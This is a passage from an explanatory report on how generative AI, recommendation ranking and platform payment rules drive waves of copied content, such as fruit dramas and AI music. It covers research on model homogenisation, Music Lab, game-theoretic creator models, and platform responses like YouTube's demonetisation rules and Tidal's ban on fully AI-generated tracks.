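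Preference training may matter more for stories than it did in Fortier and colleagues' tests. In one family of small models, the version with only instruction tuning was less repetitive than the later versions.

Models from different companies also appear to be growing more alike. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, matching each with models from other companies released around the same time. Average similarity rose from about 0.50 to just over 0.60 when models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68 on the requests Jiang and colleagues had used. The larger increase may partly reflect layout, because the researchers treated each list of uses as one text and did not control for its length.

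### Asking for something different

A creator who dislikes a model's usual answer can ask for an original one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such requests, including telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers' vectors spread out in many more directions. With the two most effective requests, the most common idea's share of the answers that had a recognisable core idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers with no recognisable core idea roughly doubled. Much of the extra spread may therefore have been in wording.

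Stories were harder to change. Thennal and Hatzel had models take turns writing, showed each model every earlier story in its group, and asked for one as different as possible from those. The results were still much closer to other models' stories than to people's. Raising the randomness setting had little effect on models that had gone through preference training.

*IDEAFix* (2026) examined prompts meant to encourage creative thinking. With these prompts, individual ideas became more novel, but the models kept proposing digital and technological solutions. Creators who ask for originality may therefore stand out from those who don't, but still produce work that resembles one another's.

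### People who send similar prompts

Specific instructions leave less for the model to fill in, but many users write generic ones. In *Patterns of Creativity*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) studied two collections of image prompts, one from 2022 and one from the image-sharing site CivitAI, covering October 2023 to April 2024. They scored each prompt's originality by how rare its topics and topic combinations were, then sorted the prompts into three groups. Nearly 70 percent of the CivitAI prompts fell into the least original group. Users in both collections relied on stock phrases such as "cinematic", "highly detailed" and "8K".

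The researchers also compared 975 portraits made from prompts with common words with 975 made from prompts with rarer ones. The portraits from rarer wording varied more, with an average distance of 6.75 from the centre of their group, compared with 5.42 for those from common wording. However, the published formula for rarity multiplies a prompt's score by its length, so the greater variety may come partly from longer prompts.

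CivitAI users who wanted likes had little reason to be original. An image with a feminine subject received about four more likes than an otherwise similar one, and subject matter predicted likes better than any of the measures of originality did. Some similar prompts also come from a common source, since online guides spread stock phrases and teachers such as Xiaonan sell complete prompts.

A tool's design can also affect how much people vary their requests. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2024) compared equally active users of two image generators from 2022 and early 2023. The first generator produced a new variant whenever the user clicked on the better of two pictures, while the second required a prompt each time. Users of the first wrote an average of 8.7 different prompts, and users of the second wrote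 58. The sites had different purposes, since the first was collecting ratings, so the interface may not explain the whole gap.

### When AI imitation adds variety

Imitation by AI doesn't always make works more alike. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, simulated such imitation using all 104,761 articles that Danish news organisations published online in 2022. They grouped the articles by event and replaced 10 to 50 percent of them with AI versions. The model either rewrote one randomly chosen article in the style of another outlet (single-source imitation) or combined two articles about the same event (multi-source imitation).

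Danish outlets often reuse text from Ritzau, the national news agency. Articles about the same event had an average similarity of 0.79, or 0.70 without the articles that relied on Ritzau. Single-source and multi-source imitation both made the full, more uniform set more varied. In the set without Ritzau material, single-source imitation made articles more alike as the number of AI versions grew, while multi-source imitation made them less alike. The pattern was the same with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta.

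Johansen and Baumann attribute this to the model pulling articles towards its own typical style, which acts as an attractor. The effect depends on where that style lies relative to the existing coverage. In a simple example, a single number describes an article's style, and the model's typical style is 6. The model rewrites the first and third of four articles, moving each halfway from its original style to 6.

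| Coverage | Human articles | After two rewrites | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3.5, 1, 4, 2 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Varied | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 3, 4, 7, 12 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

When the coverage is uniform, the rewrites differ from the tightly clustered originals and so add something new. When the coverage is varied, the model's style lies in the middle of the range, so the rewrites move towards the middle and the average difference between pieces shrinks. Combining two sources can produce a mixture unlike either one, which may be why imitating multiple sources added variety in both settings.

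Average similarity and its spread can also change separately. Suppose a journalist's article has similarities of 0.85, 0.79 and 0.73 to three others about the same event. An AI version replacing it might score 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. The average falls from 0.79 to 0.74, so the AI version is less like the other articles. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from about 0.05 to 0.02, because the AI version is nearly equally similar to all three. In the uniform coverage, the OpenAI model's articles differed from human ones by about this much on both measures. A reader would find AI articles less like a typical human one, but would find fewer articles that were unusually close to some reports and far from others.

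The added variety was mostly in style. AI versions dropped many more names and numbers than they added, and they lost more when combining two sources than when rewriting one. The DeepSeek model wrote longer articles than journalists did but still included fewer names and numbers. AI versions also had a more emotional tone.

Some of the variety may have come from the instructions to differ from the sources in language, tone and themes. A creator who wants to reproduce a hit might instead ask for a close match. The simulation also chose sources at random and replaced existing articles, whereas in a cascade many creators copy the same few successes and add their copies to the existing works. Because the models rewrote only human articles, the results exclude any drift from copying copies.

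### Telling copying from a shared model

A shared model adds to a cascade when creators copy a hit's premise and let the model fill in the rest. Someone who asks for a fruit drama about an affair takes the idea from the hit, but the model may give everyone the same faces and plot twists. The copies then have more in common than the hit alone would explain. A shared model can also weaken the innovation that limits a cascade, since creators who ask it for a new format may all get the same one.

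To check whether similar works are copies or were just made with the same model, a researcher could generate fruit dramas with the tools creators use, using prompts that don't describe the hit. Suppose 30 percent of the generated dramas star a strawberry. If 30 percent of the dramas on a platform do too, the model is enough to explain the similarity. If the platform's share jumps to 80 percent after a strawberry drama goes viral, copying is the better explanation. The researcher would need a model trained before the hit, since a later model's training data may include it.

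Copying can also be hard to detect when a model changes a work's wording or images. As the Danish simulation showed, an AI rewrite can have a lower similarity score than the article it replaces even though it takes its facts from a rival. A platform could therefore seem to become more varied while its creators copy one another more. For a drama, comparing the order of plot events would probably reveal more copying than comparing the wording or pictures.

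## How ranking and payment rules reward copies

A creator can copy a hit within hours, but the copy earns nothing until a platform shows it to people. The platform's ranking system determines how many people see it, and its payment rules determine how much the creator earns from those views.

### How a new video finds its first viewers

A new video has no views, so the ranking system has to use its other features to predict who might like it. In the procedure Zou and Xu describe, that prediction determines the first test audience.

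*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how this can work on a simulated platform. The platform's ranking software gathers about 100 videos for each viewer. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, some from the fastest-spreading 1 percent of all videos, and some have vectors close to the vector for the viewer's tastes. The software then scores these videos on their quality, age, match with the viewer's tastes, and the viewer's social ties. New videos go through a similar series of tests, starting with 100 to 500 showings.

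Real platforms keep many of their ranking and payment rules secret. According to Search Engine Journal, success in Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, depends on whether viewers keep watching past the first two or three seconds. YouTube has not confirmed how heavily its software weights each signal.

Resembling a hit helps a video most when the system chooses its test audience. Suppose fans of any format like 20 percent of the videos they see in it, while other people like 2 percent. The system already has data on who enjoys fruit dramas, so it shows a new one to 100 fans and gets about 20 likes. The musical about tax inspectors has potential fans too, but the system can't identify them, so it picks 100 people at random. If ten of them happen to be fans, the musical gets about four likes. If a video needs ten likes to reach a larger audience, the fruit drama will almost always pass and the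 musical almost never will, even though their fans enjoy them equally.

The advantage shrinks if the platform compares each video with similar ones, as Zou and Xu say it does. The new fruit drama then has to beat the average of 20 likes for other fruit dramas, which it will do only 44 percent of the time. A weaker copy that fans like 15 percent of the time will beat that average about 7 percent of the time.

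A copy can also put viewers off similar videos. On the simulated platform, liking or finishing a video pulls a viewer's taste vector towards it, and skipping it immediately pushes the vector away. A viewer who skips one dull fruit drama is therefore less likely to be shown another, whoever made it. But the push is weaker than the pull, so if she finishes half of the fruit dramas she sees and skips the rest, her taste vector will still move towards them. The software also limits how often the same creator appears in a feed, which hinders someone who posts 50 variants from one account, but not 50 people who post one each.

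### Parallel worlds in Music Lab

The classic evidence for cumulative advantage comes from Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they wanted.

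One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts.

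They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If there are *S* songs and song *i* has a share *mᵢ* of all downloads, it is

$$G=\frac{1}{2S}\sum_i\sum_j |m_i-m_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if one of many songs gets every download. It is 0.45 for four songs with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of downloads.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts. Results also differed from world to world. Good songs seldom flopped and poor ones seldom became hits, but those in between could rank almost anywhere. In the first of the two experiments behind these results, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw counts also saw the songs in a single column, most downloaded first, and success became still more unequal and less predictable.

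When listeners follow download counts, chance alone can make one song far more popular than an equally good one. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After 1,000 listeners, there is about a one in five chance that one of the songs will have at least 90 percent of the downloads. This would almost never happen if listeners ignored the counts and tossed a coin.

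The column gave popular songs a better position as well as a higher count. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Epstein, Groh and colleagues cite later work by Hogg and Lerman in which position mattered twice as much as social influence. If the same is true of video platforms, changing the order of the feed would weaken cumulative advantage more than hiding view counts would. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) also argues that unpredictability depends on how a market uses social influence, and that ranking by quality reduces it.

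In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered. Epstein and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Antenore and colleagues that found no social influence. It used only ten songs, so participants, unlike users of a platform with billions of videos, could try every option and had little need for other people's opinions.

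Epstein and colleagues repeated Music Lab with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, which visitors could vote for in 16 separate worlds. When people could see earlier votes, success again became concentrated and hard to predict. Some worlds also developed local trends, which the researchers found to be more diverse.

Nobody in these experiments made new works in response to the winners. If producers had copied the top song in each Music Lab world, the eight worlds might have developed different crazes. A large platform resembles a single world, so the format that its creators copy may be ahead partly because of luck.

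### When creators crowd together and when they spread out

Economists use game theory to study how competitors adapt to each other. Harold Hotelling published the best-known model of crowding in 1929. In a popular version, two ice-cream sellers choose where to stand on a 100-metre beach. Bathers are spread evenly along the beach and buy from the nearer seller. If the sellers stand at 25 and 75 metres, each gets half of the customers. But the first seller can move to 60 metres and get 67.5 percent. The second can respond in the same way, and they end up side by side in the middle. Each again has half of the customers, but the average bather now walks 25 metres instead of 12.5.

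If viewers' tastes are spread along a line from romance to horror, two creators will make nearly identical videos for the average viewer. Three creators won't all stay in the middle, because one who moves slightly to either side gets nearly half of the audience instead of a third.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) shows that Hotelling's game is a special case of competition for recommendations. In the paper's broader model, creators' incentives depend on how often the system explores, or shows people something other than its best guess. Frequent exploration encourages creators to make works with broad appeal, and very little exploration encourages them to specialize.

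Suppose a platform has ten creators, 600 viewers who watch only romance and 400 who watch only horror, and shows each viewer one video. If it picks videos at random, each creator reaches about 100 people, so a romance gets about 60 views and a horror video about 40. All ten creators will make romances, and the horror fans will have nothing to watch. If the platform matches videos to tastes, the romance creators share 600 views and the horror creators share 400. Six creators will then make romances and four will make horror videos, with 100 views each. A horror creator who switched to romance would get about 86.

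Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, found the same pattern in simulations based on data about films, music and clothing rental. As recommendations became more random, creators specialized less and engagement fell. However, these models treat viewers' tastes as already known to the system. On a real platform, some random exposure may be the only way for unusual work to reach the people who would like it.

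The cost of quality matters too. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) represents each work as a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. The cost of a work is its quality raised to the power β, so costs rise more steeply when β is higher. A romance video with the vector (1, 0) costs 1, as does a horror video with the vector (0, 1). A video that satisfies both audiences as well as these two do has the vector (1, 1). Its length is √2, so it costs 2 to the power β/2.

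| β | Cost of two separate videos | Cost of one that does both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

When β is low, the cheapest way to please everyone is a single video that does both, and all creators can settle on the same genre. Above 2, specializing is cheaper. For two equally large audiences whose taste vectors have a cosine similarity of *s*, creators start to specialize when β exceeds

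$$\frac{2}{1-s}$$

This threshold is 2 for audiences with nothing in common and 10 for audiences with a similarity of 0.8. Creators are therefore more likely to settle on one genre when viewers have similar tastes.

The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold, so a flood of newcomers would not by itself add genres. Making every work a hundred times cheaper with AI wouldn't add them either, because creators would compete by raising quality in the same genres. To add genres, AI would have to change how steeply costs rise with quality. Creators in the model do have a reason to leave a crowded genre, because profits fall to zero when everyone makes the same one, while specialists can earn money.

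All these models describe where competition settles once everyone has adjusted, and a craze may end before then. They also allow for copying within a genre, since all six romance creators could tell the same story.

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models a human creator competing with an AI that resembles a fast copier. The AI works for free, learns from her output and always picks the topic where it can currently please viewers most. On topics that date quickly, such as news, she sometimes needs to stop posting for a while so that the AI's material goes stale. On lasting topics, such as history, the AI eventually learns enough to drive her out. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion using a different model, in which people and AI can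 coexist.

### AI advice on a simulated platform

Zhang and colleagues used their simulated platform to test what happens when AI advises creators. They gave the language model GPT-4 each creator's recent results and the top trending hashtags, and had it write a three-day plan. They instructed it to select a trending hashtag "to ride" and connect it to the creator's niche, so it recommended a form of success-biased copying. Creators without AI advice followed a fixed template. In a second experiment, GPT-4 forecast trends for the platform, which then promoted likely hits early.

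| Experiment | Condition | Average watch time | Gini coefficient of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to creators | Fixed template | 9.680 seconds | 0.953 |
| | AI plans | 9.668 seconds | 0.942 |
| Trend forecasts | No intervention | 9.656 seconds | 0.886 |
| | AI forecasts | 9.785 seconds | 0.964 |

AI advice made almost no difference to watch time and may have spread views slightly more evenly. Creators earned 3.6 percent more from viewers' gifts, but revenue varied by more than that from run to run, and the researchers ran each condition only three times. Forecasts had a clearer effect, raising watch time by about 1 percent and making views much more concentrated. On this platform, at least, concentration depended more on what the ranking system promoted than on how creators planned their videos.

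Zhang and colleagues asked whether AI advice would make creators behave alike, but they did not compare the plans. Their closest measure was the variety of hashtags in the forecasting experiment. Under every policy, it was equivalent to about 22 equally common hashtags, and the scores were identical to three decimal places. They took this as a sign that AI forecasts did not narrow the range of topics, but it may also mean that the policies could not affect hashtags in the simulation.

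The simulation is also poorly suited to studying copies. It represents a video as a category, some keywords and several lists of numbers. The ranking software can match videos by category and keywords, but the simulated viewers react partly to numbers that the program generates at random from a video's details. For the visual numbers, those details include the creator's identity. If two creators made exactly the same video, the program would give the two versions unrelated visual numbers, and viewers could not recognise the second as a copy.

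Researchers can rerun a simulated platform with one rule changed, which nobody can do with TikTok, but the results depend on what the designers assumed about people. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model instead of templates to write the viewers' personalities, average watch time fell by 16 percent, a far larger change than AI advice or forecasts produced. They have not yet checked the simulation against records from a real platform.

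### What the platforms pay for

YouTube pools the money from adverts that run between Shorts each month. It deducts music licensing costs, then divides the rest within each country according to creators' shares of "engaged views". YouTube says these are views where the viewer chose to continue watching. Creators keep 45 percent of their allocation. In YouTube's example, 100 million engaged views bring in £100,000, of which £10,000 goes to music licensing. A creator with a million of those views earns £405. At that rate, a video that costs 50p to make pays for itself after about 1,200 engaged views, and one that costs £50 needs about 123,000.

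An engaged view counts the same whether the video's format is original or copied. YouTube doesn't pay for unedited clips or reuploads of other people's videos, but its examples of ineligible content don't include remaking a strawberry drama with a blueberry. Separate rules on repetitious content can still cost a channel its income. The pooling formula counts views, so 100 videos that nobody watches earn nothing, although Search Engine Journal argues that pooling rewards volume above all. Making many videos pays because each cheap upload is another chance at a hit.

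From 1 February 2027, a creator will need 10 million qualified Shorts views over 90 days to receive a share of the pool that month. Until now this has been a one-time entry test, according to PPC Land's *YouTube cuts Shorts pay for channels under 10M views from February 2027*. The change could encourage a creator who reliably gets 12 million views to keep repeating her proven format, since a failed experiment could cost her the whole payment. A creator who expects 8 million will earn nothing from the pool if she carries on as before, so she might as well try something unusual or post more copies of current hits.

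PPC Land reports that YouTube also plans bonuses for smaller creators who take part in "cultural trend activations" but has not published the criteria. If the bonuses go to people who join existing trends, YouTube will be paying directly for imitation.

TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for original videos longer than a minute. As of August 2026, creators needed at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days to take part, according to Li and Banks. When it introduced the programme, TikTok (2024) said payments would depend on originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement. Play duration includes how many viewers finish a video, and Social Media Today reports that TikTok chose this measure partly to avoid favouring accounts that post excessively.

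These criteria create opposing incentives. TikTok defines originality as work that is unique to its creator and shows a personal point of view, which should discourage close copies. But search value depends on popular search terms, so making a fruit drama becomes more valuable once a craze has people searching for them. A creator can satisfy both criteria by giving a familiar format a new twist.

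Li and Banks report that Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice president of product, has said the platform treats AI slop the same as human-made content. Under that policy, a low-effort copy that attracts the same reactions as a carefully made original should get the same exposure.

A platform could instead pay more for what is in short supply. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models creators who can either make their own kind of work at a cost or get a random one from AI for free. Suppose half of the viewers want romance and half want horror, but the AI produces romance 80 percent of the time. In the model, the income from a work depends on how large its audience is relative to the supply:

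$$\text{income}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{share of viewers}}{\text{share of works}}}$$

The square root is one of several choices, and in this version creators keep all the revenue. If everyone uses AI, a romance earns 0.79 and a horror video earns 1.58, so AI users average 0.95. Someone who makes a horror video by hand at a cost of 0.80 is left with 0.78 and would earn more on average by using AI. Romances are oversupplied, and total engagement is about 5 percent lower than if supply matched demand.

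Suppose the platform adds a bonus of 0.25 for every horror video, however it was made. The handmade video then brings in 1.03 after costs. AI users get the bonus only one time in five, so their average rises to 1.00, and making horror by hand becomes worthwhile. This works without the platform detecting AI, but only if AI users have little control over what they get. Real creators can ask for a horror video, and would then collect the bonus without the cost of making one by hand.

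## What slows or ends a cascade

In Chaimanowong's model, a work earns less as more works of the same kind appear, so creators have a reason to leave a crowded format even without a bonus for making something else. Losing a format's best-known producer may do less to slow a cascade. Other people kept making fruit dramas after Ai Cinema quit because they could still profit from them.

### Crowding

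Suppose a format earns a fixed total *A*, which all the copies share equally, and each copy costs *c* to make. With *n* copies, each earns *A*/*n*. Another creator can make a profit as long as this exceeds *c*, so people stop entering when the number of copies reaches about

$$n=\frac{A}{c}$$

A format that earns $10,000 can cover the cost of 100 copies at $100 each, or 10,000 copies at $1 each. Cheap tools therefore let a cascade grow much larger before further copying becomes unprofitable.

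The calculation assumes that creators have no other profitable use for their time. If a creator could use the same time to earn a $4 profit in another format, a $1 copy effectively costs her $5, and entry stops at 2,000 copies. A new craze can therefore draw producers away from an old one that still has its audience.

To avoid overcrowding a format, creators must also know how many rivals they have. Suppose 50 copies are earning $200 each, and 20,000 people see this and post their own on the same day. If total earnings stay at $10,000, each copy then earns about 50 cents, half of the $1 it cost to make. Because each creator loses only about 50 cents, many may try again, and the format could stay overcrowded for some time.

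The total may also change as copies appear. Chaimanowong assumes that extra works increase total engagement, but by less and less, because viewers have limited time. For example, suppose a format's total income is $1,000 times the square root of the number of copies. Copies may instead put people off, so that the total starts at, say, $10,000 and falls by $1 with each copy.

| Effect of copies on total income | Copies at $100 each | Copies at $1 each |
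|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 |
| They attract viewers | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| They put viewers off | 99 | 5,000 |

A real format may go through three stages: early copies introduce people to the joke, later ones compete for the same viewers, and eventually people tire of it. This fatigue matters most when copying costs almost nothing. If the total income from a format stayed fixed at $10,000, free copying would never stop. But if each copy reduced that total by $1, copying would stop at 10,000 copies because no income would be left.

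Sales figures from CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and 3D printing, seem to show crowding. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), listings grew by 18.5 percent in the year to May 2026, while the number of models sold grew by 5.1 percent and the average price fell by 9.7 percent. If that is the average price of models sold, total revenue fell by about 5 percent and revenue per listing by about 20 percent. Prices fell most for the lowest-rated models. In *Has anyone else stopped uploading new models due to low sales?*, a seller called ecati described giving up after sales on two marketplaces dropped almost to zero, but did not know whether the cause was AI, saturation or something else.

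### How much sameness audiences want

Audiences can enjoy a lot of repetition. Jing, DeDeo and Ahn (2019), in *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online*, studied 609,812 short works on Archive of Our Own, a site where fans write about existing characters. They compared each story with the average of the stories about the same fictional world from the previous six months. They measured novelty in two ways, by a story's words and by its topics.

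More novel stories received fewer kudos, the site's version of likes. After adjustment for factors such as popular character pairings, a 0.05 increase in novelty was associated with about 22 percent fewer kudos on the word measure and 63 percent fewer on the topic measure. A few extremely novel stories were exceptions. One, which repeats "I am groot" 437 times, received 67,219 kudos, the most on the site.

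This contradicts a common theory that people prefer moderate novelty. Jing and colleagues cite research finding that songs that differed somewhat from competing songs did best on the main American singles chart, and that films that balanced the familiar and the new earned the most. They argue that price, advertising and media coverage may have influenced those results, whereas fan fiction is free and has little promotion. But people read fan fiction for characters they already know, so they may want more familiarity than other audiences. On Artbreeder, pictures that were more novel got slightly more likes.

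The fan fiction result also doesn't show that readers want copies. A story can be close to the average without closely resembling any particular story, while a copy of the Groot story would score as highly novel. Kudos also depend on how many people open a story, and more novel stories got fewer visits, so readers may have passed over unusual stories without disliking the ones they read.

Gurjar and colleagues found that audiences got tired when creators followed a hit with posts that were too similar to each other, but that staying close to the hit itself helped. A format can therefore probably last a long time if its copies vary enough, so fatigue doesn't reliably slow or end a cascade.

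### Handmade hits

In 2026, two Chinese productions made without AI became hits. *ENEMY*, an eight-episode series totaling 38 minutes, passed 800 million views, Sixth Tone reports. *Ji Shi Yi Dao*, a 90-minute film that its two creators funded with about 300,000 yuan of their savings, received more than 6.1 million likes on Douyin.

Viewers praised both productions as *shou cuo*, or "hand-rubbed", a popular term for works made without AI. One viewer in Shanghai said the stories and pictures in AI dramas mostly seemed alike, while in these two she could sense the makers' own ideas.

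Both productions still used familiar formats. They combine Chinese opera with "infinite flow", a genre usually traced to a 2007 web novel, in which people pass through a series of parallel worlds and must complete missions to survive. If other producers now make handmade opera dramas, these hits could start their own cascade, though a slower and more expensive one. The two hits also don't show that handmade works usually succeed, because the handmade films that nobody watched didn't make the news.

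Audiences sometimes punish creators for using AI. In August 2026 Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber, said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video, and fans recognised the phrase as typical of chatbots. Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research, which led to a fierce backlash. The threat of backlash probably deters creators with a reputation to protect, like Green, more than someone who runs six anonymous accounts and can abandon one that viewers dislike.

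### When buyers have to pay

CGTrader's figures also show what happened when people had to pay for AI-generated work.

| AI-generated models' share | Start of the year | End of the year | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 14.8% | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Purchases | About 1% | About 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Revenue | – | – | 1.1% |

For the year as a whole, 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* was roughly right to conclude that almost nobody was buying AI-generated models, but their share of purchases more than tripled. Their share of uploads rose by more percentage points than their share of purchases, which fits what Dalia Lašaitė, CGTrader's chief executive, told 404 Media about AI uploads growing faster than AI purchases. Relative to its starting level, however, the share of purchases grew faster.

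Comparing uploads with purchases also puts new models at a disadvantage. Buyers choose from a catalogue of more than two million models, many on sale for years. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that CGTrader had accepted AI-generated models for only about a year. A fairer test would compare AI-generated models with human-made ones uploaded in the same month.

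Quality still seems to be a problem. In CGTrader's survey, 20 percent of buyers had tried AI-generated models and found them inadequate, 7 percent used them only after heavy editing, and 5 percent said they worked well. The revenue figures imply that the average AI-generated model sold for about 40 percent of the price of the average human-made one. Buyers who want to print a model are especially demanding, because gaps in its surface can ruin the print.

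Buyers reject AI-generated work in some markets but not in others. Rogelberg also describes a 2025 Stanford University study of an art marketplace where people moved towards AI-generated images. A picture only has to look good, so its flaws may matter less. The bar is even lower for short videos, because watching one takes a few seconds and no money, and a bad copy can collect views before anyone realises it is bad.

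None of this shows how many of the AI-generated models imitated bestsellers. But if buyers keep ignoring most of them, mass uploading will be profitable only while it costs almost nothing. CGTrader now says it ranks models by sales, buyers' ratings and other signs of quality, not by volume. That should push unwanted copies down the results, although ranking by sales also favors models that are already popular.

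### YouTube's rules and removals

YouTube has long refused to pay for repetitive videos. In July 2025 it renamed this policy "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covered mass-produced work. The policy's wording at the time mainly concerned videos that resembled others on the same channel. Fifty people could therefore each have posted one fruit drama without breaking the policy, even though one person who posted 50 might have broken it.

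The July 2026 version of YouTube's monetization rules also excludes content that "mimics existing formats or stories to a degree that the videos feel interchangeable". A spokesperson said in Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) that the rules had not changed. YouTube still pays for short videos that put a personal spin on a trend, so a reviewer has to decide whether a change such as replacing a strawberry with a blueberry counts as a personal spin.

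People upload more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter, and YouTube acknowledges that its reviewers can't check them all. The reviewers may concentrate on a channel's main theme and its newest and most viewed videos. A copy could therefore attract most of its audience before anyone reviews it, but YouTube can withhold or take back its maker's earnings after a violation. The policy affects only payment, so videos that earn nothing can stay online if they follow the site's other rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*.

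YouTube has also removed whole channels. In January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce low-quality AI content using the company's systems for fighting spam and clickbait (Fortune, 2026). That month YouTube took down 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels on a list kept by Kapwing, a video-editing company. It deleted 11 of them, and the other five lost all their videos. According to Kapwing figures reported by Net Influencer, the 16 channels had a total of 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. OutlierKit, a vendor's blog, attributes the removals to YouTube's rules on spam and deception rather than its payment rules.

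Kapwing also reported that at least 18 channels had been deleted or hidden, according to Tubefilter (2026), which said AI slop remained prevalent on the site. Kapwing's list still had 84 other channels, and nobody appears to have measured whether those or new channels gained the viewers of the deleted or hidden ones.

The crowding calculation suggests that new copies might replace those a platform deletes. Suppose a platform deletes 2,000 of 10,000 copies that cost $1 each to make. The remaining 8,000 then earn $1.25 each, which makes the format profitable again and attracts 2,000 new copies. To shrink the format for good, a platform has to make people expect less income from it. If it refuses to pay for half of the copies, chosen at random, and spends the money on other formats, entry stops at 5,000. If it divides that money among the copies it does pay for, entry still stops at 10,000,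 because each creator has half the chance of being paid but would receive twice as much.

### Creators caught by mistake

YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video resembles AI slop. Viewers can notice an overused plot whether or not its maker used AI, but they may also rate a video as slop because they dislike it for other reasons. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports doubts about the survey's accuracy and concern that Google might use the answers to train its own video models.

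Constantin also describes complaints from people who make videos without AI but never appear on camera. These "faceless" creators say YouTube's ranking system now favours visible hosts and treats their work like slop. Channels lose viewers for many reasons, so we can't tell from their complaints how many of them lost viewers because of the crackdown.

YouTube's payment rules make it harder for creators who don't appear on camera to prove that their work is their own. Under its policy on reused material, YouTube can stop paying a whole channel if reviewers can't clearly tell who made the videos. The policy lists videos that mainly feature the uploader as acceptable, so a creator on camera can easily meet the standard, but someone who narrates over stock footage may have to explain what she contributed.

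Even a small error rate would affect many people. If people uploaded 15 million videos a day that they had made without AI, a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag 15,000 of them a day.

### Music services

Before banning wholly AI-generated tracks, the music streaming service Tidal tried removing the financial reward for them. Earlier in 2026, it began labelling these tracks and excluding them from royalties. They still made up 43 percent of the tracks it received over 90 days, and more than 60 percent on 6 November, according to Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*. Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI* confirms that Tidal had already excluded the 43 percent from its royalty pool.

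Withholding royalties may have reduced the uploads, but it evidently didn't stop them. One likely reason is that music distributors often send a track to many services at once, so a creator whose track earns money elsewhere saves nothing by leaving out Tidal.

In November Tidal announced that it would reject and remove wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December. *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Tidal expected to delete 29 million tracks. *Tidal to ban AI-generated music in December* (MobileSyrup, 2026) contrasts this with Spotify and Apple Music, which it says only label such music. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube has begun excluding fully AI-generated tracks from music subscription revenue.

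An opinion article, Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, gives an economic explanation for such rules. On a subscription service, every track is paid from the same royalty pool, so an AI track that people stream takes money from other musicians. The article argues that YouTube, which depends mainly on advertising, has less reason to act. YouTube's later change fits that argument because it applies to subscription money.

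These rules restrict how music is made, not whether it imitates other music. Tidal will reject a piece made entirely by AI even if it is unusual, but will accept a close imitation of a hit if a person made it with some help from AI. The rules will limit a cascade only where copying depends on full automation.

### What labels and fees might do

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material and now adds some labels itself. According to RouteNote, a music distributor, these labels can be permanent if a video comes from YouTube's own AI tools or carries data identifying it as fully AI-generated. Creators can appeal some of the other labels.

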